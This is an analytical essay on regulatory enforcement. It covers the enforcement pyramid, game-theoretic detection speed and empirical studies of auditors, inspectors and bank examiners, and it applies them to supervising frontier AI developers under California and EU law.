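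The threat also has to look real. The British water pollution inspectors whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s could threaten polluters only with tiny fines, so they bluffed, emphasizing the humiliation of a court appearance and saying little about the fine. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this could last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined firm could expose the bluff. Frontier AI developers can afford the litigation that would take.

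### Why the speed of detection matters

The game theory behind the pyramid comes from *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984). In each round, a firm complies or evades, and the agency is flexible or strict. Scholz illustrates the game with air pollution, using figures loosely based on two Californian cases. If the firm complies and the agency is flexible, the firm spends $2 million a year and cuts its emissions by 100 tons. If the firm evades and the agency is strict, the firm spends $3 million and cuts only 75 tons. A firm that evades under a flexible agency spends $1 million, and one that complies under a strict agency spends $4 million.

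If an agency and a firm deal with each other only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so neither cooperates. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the agency can play "tit for tat", staying flexible until the firm cheats, being strict in the next round, and becoming flexible again once the firm complies. The enforcement pyramid adds more levels of strictness to this strategy.

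Whether the strategy works depends on how much the firm cares about the future. The discount factor, d, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to the firm today. Scholz also observes that slow detection has the same effect as longer rounds, because the firm gains from cheating for longer before the agency reacts. These points give a simple condition for cooperation. Let T be the firm's payoff in each round of an undetected breach, R its payoff when both sides cooperate, and P its payoff when they fight. Suppose the agency takes k rounds to detect a breach and then fights the firm forever.

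Cooperating for ever is worth R / (1 − d). Cheating brings T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth:

[T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the agency must catch breaches within six rounds. Cooperation is worth 30 to this firm. Cheating is worth 28.7 if detection takes six rounds and 30.9 if it takes seven, so one extra round of delay makes cheating the better choice even though the sanction is the same.

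An impatient firm leaves the agency less time. With d = 0.8, the limit falls from six rounds to three. A lab that believes the next few months will decide its race with a rival may be very impatient. If a round is a month and d is 0.9, a yearly audit is too slow, because a lab could skip a test the day after the auditors leave and benefit for nearly twelve rounds.

Forgiveness also shortens the time limit for catching breaches. Real agencies do not stay strict with a firm forever, and under tit for tat a firm can cheat, comply through a round of strict treatment, and then cheat again. Scholz shows that preventing this requires a stricter condition, which also depends on the firm's payoff when it complies under a strict agency. If that payoff is 0 in the example above, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the agency must catch breaches within three rounds. A forgiving regulator therefore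 needs faster inspectors. It could also start higher up the pyramid with repeat offenders.

The inspector's skill also affects whether a repeated inspection gives a new chance of catching a breach. Suppose that an inspector has the same chance of catching it in every round, even after missing it before. In the original example, with permanent conflict after detection, a chance of one in nine per round is then enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But an inspector who does not know that a job scheduler keeps its own log will miss the same unmonitored run every time. For that inspector k is infinite, and the firm can cheat indefinitely.

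Workload can have a similar effect. Scholz cites figures showing that the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had 1,515 sites per inspector, compared with 63 in a California dairy programme with a more cooperative reputation. Inspectors with that many sites cannot know which firms deserve flexible treatment. An AI agency would have only a few companies to watch, so its problem would be understanding each one in enough depth. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, which examines how civil society reacts to this kind of enforcement, also concludes that inspectorates would need to be more competent to build closer ties with society.

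The reward for cooperating matters as much as the threat. In another of Scholz's examples, a firm's discount factor must exceed 0.67 before it cooperates. If the agency lets cooperative firms meet the same goals at 10% lower cost, the threshold drops to 0.23. But if the agency gets better at monitoring only the firms that already cooperate, the threshold rises to 0.92, because freedom from close supervision was part of the reward. An AI regulator that wanted to monitor every lab constantly would have to offer cooperative labs another reward, such as quicker reviews of new models.

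### Outside groups as a guard against capture

Repeated contact between the same people makes cooperation possible, but it also makes regulatory capture easier. The study of 96 Australian agencies found that agencies were more cooperative if they dealt with few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably meet all three conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the findings could be evidence of either healthy cooperation or capture. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion are the usual remedies for capture, but they destroy the relationships the pyramid depends on.

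Their solution is "tripartism", which adds an outside group to enforcement as a third party. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law. If officials go easy on a firm, the group can expose them or act itself. In workplace safety, the simplest case, a union representative walks round the factory with the inspector, attends the closing meeting, and can take the firm to court if the inspector lets a serious hazard pass. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that without such third parties regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

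The American AI laws offer outsiders very little of this, because they allow redacted documents and limit private suits. Nobody represents the public in talks between a lab and a state, and a whistleblower can supply information but can't take part in the talks.

Choosing the third player would also be hard. Ayres and Braithwaite accept groups with a stake of their own, and suggest that car rental firms might be good guardians of car quality because they know cars and suffer when the cars are bad. By the same logic, businesses that build products on AI models might watch over the labs, though they may care more about reliability than about catastrophe. A safety nonprofit would have better motives, but if it depended on the labs for access to their models, the labs could capture it as well. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the role, so that a group that grows too comfortable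 can lose it.

### Tests of the theory

Nielsen and Parker ran the most direct test in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009). They asked firms investigated by the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, how the agency had reacted to them at each stage and how they had reacted in turn. Then they compared two versions of the theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the agency answers cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness. In the "restorative justice" version, it tries to repair harm and rebuild the firm's commitment to the law.

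They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but it did not seem to change their attitudes. For the restorative approach, there was clearer evidence of better attitudes but none of better behaviour. This is weak support for a theory that predicts both, but it doesn't refute the theory, because an agency that rarely plays tit for tat gives researchers few cases to study. The data also record what firms perceived, and a firm may not notice that an official was being lenient. But the theory depends on firms noticing, so it was sensible to measure perceptions.

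Parker and Nielsen also wrote about the ACCC's public image in *The Fels Effect*. As ACCC chair, Allan Fels had used the media aggressively to promote tough enforcement, and opinions of this were sharply divided. Parker and Nielsen argue that the two camps held equally one-dimensional theories of how a regulator should behave, one relying on conflict and deterrence and the other on cooperation and voluntary compliance. The pyramid combines the two, so a regulator who follows it may disappoint both camps.

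Other researchers studied how officials enforce rules in practice. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) combined observation, interviews and a survey. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the style they thought best. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) examined how Australia's securities regulator used its power to seek civil penalties. In principle the penalties fit neatly into a pyramid, but the regulator did not use them as the theory envisages.

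Together, these studies suggest that the pyramid is hard to apply and that its benefits are modest when agencies do apply it. They do not show how well it would work for an agency whose staff could apply it consistently. Consistency would be easier for an AI agency, because a team that deals with six companies can discuss every case together, which a large food inspectorate cannot do.

### Objections and replies

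Some critics think the pyramid leaves out too much of what a regulator must respond to. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that regulators should also consider a firm's culture and ways of thinking, the institutions around the agency, how its different tools interact, whether its whole approach is working, and how all of these change. Much of the research they review concerns what inspectors do on site, but an agency also has to find the breaches. One of their examples is a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. Their broader view seems right for AI. A lab's conduct may depend more on a rival's release date than on anything an official says, and a regulator who escalated without knowing about that competition would misread the lab's behaviour.

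An inspector would also find this advice harder to remember and apply than "start gently and escalate if they resist", because it lists factors that are all changing at once. Baldwin and Black's questions are probably more useful to the agency's managers, who can review them every few months.

Another worry is that firms will get mixed signals. An official who visits for a friendly chat in March and sues in May may lose the firm's trust without frightening it. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that a good regulator keeps punishment in the background, gives plenty of warning before each step, and never threatens a firm that is cooperating. They also point out that people within a firm can want different things. In nursing homes, a staff member nearly always tipped off the inspectors about something, and safety managers in coal mines sometimes asked inspectors to insist on repairs that head office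 had refused to pay for. A friendly visit can therefore produce the evidence for a tough response later. The Dutch findings are a problem for this reply, since inspectors there came across as more coercive than they intended. Inspectors of AI labs would need practice in giving warnings that sound as serious as they are.

The most important objection for AI comes from Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that gradual escalation is inappropriate when there is a serious risk of catastrophic or irreversible damage, because the disaster may happen before the regulator reaches a strong enough sanction. They also proposed a three-sided pyramid, in which government, the firms themselves and outside groups can each apply pressure. If the government has no suitable sanction at some level, an insurer or a major customer might.

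Defenders of the pyramid can reply that starting at the bottom is only a presumption. Ayres and Braithwaite say there are no universal solutions and the best strategy depends on context. This makes their theory more sensible but harder to test, since an agency that breaks the pattern can say the context required it. A regulator can even reverse the order. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply and how they planned to do it.

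An AI regulator could also choose the starting rung based on the possible harm. A late summary of a risk assessment warrants a phone call, while a model that is helping strangers make a pathogen warrants an immediate order to switch it off, however cooperative the company has been. Many breaches of safety frameworks fall in between. Skipping a biology test harms nobody by itself, but it could leave a dangerous model undetected. The official therefore has to estimate how dangerous the untested model might be before choosing a response, which again takes technical skill.

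### A pyramid for an AI lab

*The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (Lobel, 2025) applies the pyramid to AI by classifying the tools that governments are developing, from softer, more collaborative ones to harder, more adversarial ones. Lobel also wants regulators to pay attention to skills, competition and infrastructure. Her approach helps a government decide what mix of policies to adopt, while Ayres and Braithwaite's sanction pyramid helps an official decide what to do next about one uncooperative company.

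The table sets out the rungs that such an official would have in California and in the European Union.

| Rung, from the bottom | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Possible, but the attorney general's office has lawyers, not examiners | The AI Office can raise concerns directly with companies |
| Closer inspection | No routine inspections; the attorney general can investigate a suspected breach | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model |
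| Formal warning with a deadline | Possible by letter; SB 53 sets out no procedure | The Commission can formally ask a company to comply |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Order to change a practice | Through a court, as in the state's suit against OpenAI | The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a serious risk, and fine a company that refuses |
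| Criminal prosecution | Only for a general crime such as fraud | Only under member states' general criminal law |
| Suspension | None in SB 53 | The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |
| Loss of licence | No licence exists | No licence exists |

California's enforcement pyramid has few intermediate sanctions and none at the top level. Persuasion works best when an official understands the problem and can return a month later to check whether the company fixed it, but SB 53 provides nobody to do this. If a letter fails, the official has to go almost directly to a lawsuit.

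The fine is also too small to deter a company from skipping a safety test to avoid a delay. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size earns about $58 million in six weeks. If finishing a test delayed a new model by six weeks, and the model would have raised revenue by 10%, the company would lose about $5.8 million, nearly six times the maximum fine for one violation. In the deterrence formula, C is $5.8 million and F is $1 million, so skipping the test would save money even if detection were certain. In that case, the fine would be enough only if the model raised revenue by less than 1.7%. A company with twenty times the revenue would lose twenty times as much from the same delay but face the same maximum fine.

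This is a rough estimate. Some of the sales counted as lost would only be delayed, and the attorney general could allege several violations at once. But a delay could cost much more if customers switched to a competitor and stayed.

In Europe, the maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue for any company with revenue above €500 million. The same six-week delay costs 1.15% of annual revenue, so complying costs less than the expected fine if the chance of receiving the full fine is above 38%. That is still a high probability for an office that has never fined an AI company, so the value of the sanction in Europe depends mostly on the inspectors.

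Companies care about more than fines. Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals, and found that they valued their reputation for its own sake, even where the scandal had not hurt profits. An official finding that a lab had broken its safety promises might matter more to the lab than a $1 million fine. But publicity works only if journalists and customers believe the finding, and the official who makes it must be able to defend it against the lab's own experts.

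At the top of the pyramid, the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, a power the American states lack, but it may find this power hard to use. Withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on at work would be like taking a television station off the air. The Commission does have experience fitting its response to a company's conduct. *Responsive competition law* (Sauter, 2025) argues that EU competition enforcement already works like a pyramid, because officials consider how companies react when they choose an instrument. But competition officials rarely have to decide within days whether a product is too dangerous to leave on the market.

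Both pyramids would benefit from a step between a fine and a withdrawal. A regulator could stop one training run, or bar a company from using a new model internally until it passes a test. These steps would take time from the company, which it values more than the money, without affecting its existing customers. Another option is to make the company pay for its own investigation. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the misconduct and on which senior managers should go. For an AI lab, the investigators would have to include engineers. The state would save money but would still need someone who could judge the quality of their report.

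## Experiments on inspectors, auditors and bank examiners

An official who receives a report paid for by the company it describes has to decide how far to trust it. Economists have studied this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors every year, because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing.

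### Auditors who depend on their clients

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

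The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and some auditors were probably inventing readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000.

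The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning (a "back-check");
- in the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

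They also ran back-checks at a sample of plants still under the old system. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

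The new system reduced that figure to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had nothing to gain from leniency. For organic waste in water, the difference equaled 89% of the legal limit. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so skill cannot explain the change. An AI audit firm with excellent engineers could also write worthless reports if its client could replace it with a more lenient firm.

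About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants seem to have cut the most. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator saved for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have achieved little without serious penalties to back them up.

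The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimated fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' soot readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

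The experiment also can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treated plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

The back-checks were a stronger threat than the one-in-five rate implies, because each audit firm filed several reports. In the first year, 18 firms filed 163 reports under the new system, or about nine each. If each report had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a firm with nine reports had an 87% chance (1 − 0.8^9) of facing at least one. An AI auditor might have only one client a year, so the same rate would leave it an 80% chance of avoiding a check. Because there are so few frontier developers, a state could afford to repeat part of every audit.

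Under Illinois's audit law, as in the old Gujarat system, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop a company from rehiring a lenient auditor, which was often the reward in Gujarat. Outright fabrication may be less common than it was there, because a frontier developer can easily afford a proper audit and an audit firm may have a reputation to protect with other clients. But the Gujarat results are a good reason not to rely on qualifications and disclosure alone.

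### More inspections or better targets

At the same time, the researchers tested whether the regulator's own officials should inspect plants more often. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so the officials could not choose where to make them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

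Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Using the experiment and a model of the regulator's behaviour, they estimated that the visits it chose cut pollution three times as much as random ones would, even though officials had poor information about plants' pollution.

This study comes closest of the randomised ones to separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of headcount. An agency needs roughly twice as many inspectors to double its visits, and in Gujarat doubling them achieved very little. Knowing which plants were dirty, and so where to send inspectors, mattered much more. The threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions, though, and the study did not test whether a better-trained inspector would have found more at the same plant.

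An AI regulator could inspect all six signatories of the White House accord, but it would have to choose which training runs, computer clusters and weeks of the year to check. If 5% of runs are unmonitored, an inspector who picks runs at random must check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding an unmonitored one. An inspector who knows the company well enough to pick out a group in which 15% are unmonitored needs to check only 19 for the same chance.

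Officials' judgement also seems to help when they choose penalties. Kang and Silveira studied why environmental regulators punish similar violations differently, and found that the differences came from each polluter's compliance costs rather than officials' own preferences. They estimate that removing this discretion would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm. This supports Bardach and Kagan's case for flexible inspectors, with better data than interviews with inspected firms.

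But inspectors can also use discretion to help people cheat. Pierce and Snyder studied car emissions tests in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. Inspectors who know how to run a test properly usually also know how to pass a car that should fail.

### Random safety inspections in California

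*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examines whether workplace inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors normally go where accidents or complaints have occurred, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would make inspections look harmful. But California also picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine and his colleagues compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006.

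Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival. When Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress, he said inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, classes it as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate, for two reasons. First, the researchers did not know the full list of workplaces from which the state had drawn its sample, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves, matching on things like industry and region. Second, inspectors had some freedom to skip workplaces on the random list. The review still considers the study well conducted, because injuries in the two groups had followed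 similar trends before the inspections.

Inspections appear to have helped more in California than extra inspections did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the Californian comparison workplaces had gone at least two years without an inspection, while nearly four-fifths of the plants in the Gujarat audit study had been inspected in the previous year. A first visit may matter much more than an additional one. If so, a modest inspection programme could achieve a lot at AI labs, which have had almost no official inspections. This is a guess, because the studies covered different hazards in different countries.

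The Californian data show that inspectors' visits can work. They record whether an inspector came but not how experienced the inspector was, so they don't help in deciding who should make the visits.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Researchers would never be allowed to randomly remove a regulator's staff, but something close to this happened to American savings banks in 1983. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) describes what happened and measures the effects.

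The banks were savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The Federal Home Loan Bank System oversaw them through twelve regional banks and a head office in Washington. Examiners worked for the head office and checked accounts for technical compliance with the rules. They had no authority to judge what a thrift's loans were worth or to ask it to correct anything. Supervisors worked for the regional banks, and their job was closer to a modern bank examiner's. They visited thrifts, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix problems.

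The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983, its regional bank moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. Before the move, the bank's president had warned that the bank needed to keep its staff, because skills such as supervision "are not routinely available in any job market". But the move was rushed and the relocation packages were poor. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Nine of the 11 who moved were clerical or administrative staff.

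That left two field agents, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, to watch nearly 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. They divided the territory, so each had about 250 thrifts. Later in the crisis, a normal load was no more than three.

The rules did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche studied the 167 thrifts in the district with federal charters, which faced nearly identical rules to federally chartered thrifts in the rest of the country. They measured the share of each thrift's assets in risky real estate, such as loans to buy and develop land, and calculated:

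effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change in the other districts)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected thrifts everywhere, such as a national change in interest rates. The two groups had also moved in parallel before the staff left, which makes the comparison more convincing.

After the move, the share of thrifts' assets in risky investments rose by about 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and the thrifts' finances. This was a big change for thrifts that had started with a share of about 7.5%. It was also dangerous, because by the mid-1980s the average thrift had a tangible net worth of less than 1% of its assets. A thrift that moved an extra 5% of its assets into risky investments and lost a fifth of that money would lose 1% of its assets, enough to wipe out its net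 worth.

Oil could also explain the result, since Texas and Louisiana had an oil boom and then a bust in these years. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this in several ways. They found that thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Ninth-district thrifts also took on more risk than thrifts in other oil states. The best test used commercial banks, and it found no change in risk-taking among them, although they could make the same risky investments in the same towns and differed in having another supervisor.

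By early 1986, many of the district's thrifts had gone two or three years without a comprehensive examination. The head of the national system persuaded ten other districts to lend a total of 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Enforcement actions then rose 76% from the previous year's level, and the additional risk-taking stopped.

The evidence for this last effect is weaker, because the main estimates end in June 1985 and the halt appears only in a graph that covers a slightly longer period. The system was also beginning to reorganise its supervision around 1986, so the blitz may not fully explain the halt. The study as a whole is also limited because all 167 thrifts lost the same supervisors at the same time, so in one sense it covers one event rather than 167. The comparison with commercial banks makes a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out.

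Between 1983 and 1990, the cost of a thrift failure, as a share of the thrift's assets, was 48 percentage points higher in the ninth district than elsewhere, or about 30 points after adjustments. Thrifts that failed there were also about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. Part of the cost of weak supervision came from letting failing thrifts stay open.

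The district lost experience as well as staff. The people who resigned were mostly those whose jobs involved judgement, and there was no similar sudden loss among the examiners who checked accounts. In the 1984 fiscal year, the share of examiners who were trainees was about twice as high in the ninth district as in the whole system. Because the number of examinations fell at the same time, the study can't separate the effect of less experience from the effect of fewer examinations.

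The slow recovery does suggest that experience was hard to replace. The district could hire, although federal staff cuts discouraged applicants, and it was still short of capacity two years later. The blitz, staffed by people who already knew the job, provided up to 1,500 person-weeks of work, about seven times what two agents could do in two years. An AI office that lost its few experts might have no other offices to borrow from.

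### The same bank under two examiners

Researchers can also study supervision through banks, because state and federal officials often take turns examining American banks with state charters. The schedule is fixed in advance, usually at 12 or 18 months, so neither the bank nor its financial condition determines who examines it next. If the two groups reach different conclusions about the same banks, the difference must come mostly from the examiners.

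Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare CAMELS ratings, the scores from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that examiners give a bank's overall condition. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

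Agarwal and colleagues considered whether the arrangement was meant to follow a quick examination by one agency with a thorough one by the other. They rejected this explanation because the state examiners were undoing the federal examiners' work. State examiners also became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak, which is when a careful examination is most useful. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) is slightly more cautious, concluding that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

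The strongest factor in the leniency was local unemployment, which suggests that state officials were protecting the local economy. A lack of money and skilled staff also mattered. There was no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. These explanations come from comparing states with each other, so they are less secure than the finding that federal examiners were stricter. But they suggest that an agency can be lenient because its staff are unwilling or unable to build a case.

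The finding about local economies is relevant to California, where several frontier developers are based. Its attorney general has been willing to take OpenAI to court, but it is less clear whether that would continue in a recession.

Later work by Agarwal and other colleagues (2024), cited in *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), found that a bank's rating also depends partly on which examiner leads the team. However, a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

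*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, tries to measure the effect of supervisors' time, using data on the hours they spent on each bank. As Kandrac and Schlusche describe the design, a bank's size rank within its region affects how much attention it gets, so similar banks in different regions can receive different amounts of supervision. In the 2020 version, according to Correia and colleagues, banks that received more attention had less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is good evidence that supervisors' time is valuable, but the study counts an hour from a veteran the same as an hour from a trainee.

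### Stricter supervision in a crisis

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Early in the crisis, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. This first assignment had a lasting effect, because overstretched agencies then spent most of their time on the banks they had already identified as troubled.

Banks assigned stricter supervision admitted to more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large increase given an average chance of failure of 3.4%. In the study of thrifts, weak supervision led to more failures because the thrifts used their freedom to take on new risks. Many of the banks in 2008, however, were already in trouble, and strict supervisors closed them sooner. Failing banks under strict supervision closed about a year earlier, and the deposit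 insurance fund's loss was lower by about 9% of their assets, compared with an average loss of 23%.

The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how well supervisors are doing. AI regulators could have the same problem with incident reports. A good inspector may cause reported breaches to rise at first, just as honest auditors in Gujarat reported more pollution even though the plants polluted less.

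The study also shows how examiners uncover information that would otherwise stay hidden. Using confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, Correia and colleagues found that banks were much more likely to correct their published accounts just after an examination. Banks within a year of failure had a 30% chance of correcting their equity downward after an examination. Such corrections account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. The rise in corrections was larger after federal examinations than after state ones, so examiners caused at least some of them.

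Examiners were also good at spotting banks that were about to fail. A model based only on their ratings identified about 75% of banks that would fail within a year, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the others. This result is partly circular, because supervisors decide when to close a bank. Examiners were worse at predicting failures further ahead. More than half of the ratings that failing banks received in their last five years were still 1 or 2, and simple financial measures predicted failure better than ratings did over longer periods. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 with a rating of 2, was unusual in keeping a good rating until the end.

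Stricter supervision reduced bank lending during the crisis, including to types of borrowers with relatively low default rates. Banks under stricter supervision also employed fewer people and had fewer branches. In a recession, reduced lending can hurt sound businesses that need loans. Correia and colleagues conclude that some temporary leniency can be the right choice in a crisis.

Other studies they review found less harm, or even benefits. Granja and Leuz (2024) found that after a lenient thrift regulator was closed, the supervision that followed led banks to fix problems in their management and lend more. Altavilla and colleagues (2020) found that supervision in Europe reduced lending to risky firms but increased it to firms that were paying their debts. The harm from strict supervision therefore seems to depend on timing. If a regulator finds problems early, it can ask the bank to fix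 them, but in a crisis it may have to choose between closing the bank and letting it carry on.

For an AI lab, the equivalent of reduced lending would be a delayed or cancelled model. Customers would lose something real, and the company could quantify the loss. The benefit would be an accident that didn't happen, which is much harder to show.

The bank crisis study's main findings come from state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Frontier developers are more like large banks, which have permanent teams of examiners and far more complicated businesses.

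### From thousands of firms to six

The studies of plants, workplaces and banks each compared hundreds of firms, but an equivalent experiment on AI labs would have about six. Suppose a regulator picked three of the six at random for inspections and left the others alone. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so even if inspections had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three inspected labs behaved better than all three of the others. The result would be even less convincing if one of the uninspected labs behaved better than an inspected one.

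Rare harms make the problem worse. If each lab had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and inspections halved it, three labs without inspections would have a 55% chance of getting through ten years with no disaster (0.98^30), and three labs with inspections would have a 74% chance (0.99^30). There would be a 40% chance that neither group had a disaster, in which case the experiment would provide no evidence that inspections had halved the risk.

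Researchers would have to count something more common, such as skipped tests or gaps in monitoring. In Gujarat, researchers measured pollution itself, which harms people. A gap in monitoring harms nobody unless something goes wrong during it, and nobody knows how closely such gaps are related to the risk of a catastrophe. A lab might also learn to fix whatever inspectors count. That would be symbolic compliance, in which the paperwork satisfies a rule but the company's conduct changes little.

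Back-checks would also be harder to use on AI audits. Two competent teams who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them is careless or lying. But competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge, because they might ask different questions or differ in their skill at eliciting that knowledge. A state that paid AI auditors for agreeing with the back-check might encourage them to copy the checker's methods instead of finding problems the checker had missed. Back-checks would work better for factual matters, such as whether a test took place and which version of the model it covered.

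Some experiments could still work inside a single company. A large lab may carry out thousands of training runs, and an inspector could choose at random which to examine. If 5% of runs normally had a gap in monitoring and the prospect of an inspection halved that, a study would need about 900 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The engineers would have to know in advance which runs might be inspected, or they would have no reason to treat them differently. But then they might take more care with those runs and less with the rest.

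The effects could also spread from one group to the other. In Gujarat, audit firms that had recently faced a back-check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other such plants, apparently because they realised someone might check those too. Engineers who share an office would hear about inspections even faster. This spread would be good for safety, but it would make inspections look less effective than they were.

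## Inspection and staffing records from drug and device regulation

An AI regulator overseeing six labs could not repeat the Gujarat experiment, but it could learn from agencies that have recorded thousands of inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs, medical devices and most of the country's food, records which investigator (its term for an inspector) visited each plant and what they found. Researchers have used those records to study whether it matters who inspects.

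### How the FDA inspects a plant

The FDA inspects drug plants for three reasons, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Before approving a new drug, the agency may check that the plant can make it properly and that the data in the company's application are genuine. Once a drug is on sale, investigators make routine surveillance inspections. They also make "for-cause" inspections to follow up a complaint, a defect or an earlier sanction.

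The agency's drug centre chooses plants for surveillance by ranking its catalogue of plants with a risk model. It sends the list to the separate office that employs the investigators, which cannot visit every plant. In the 2019 fiscal year, that office carried out about 1,700 inspections, when the catalogue held about 4,200 plants.

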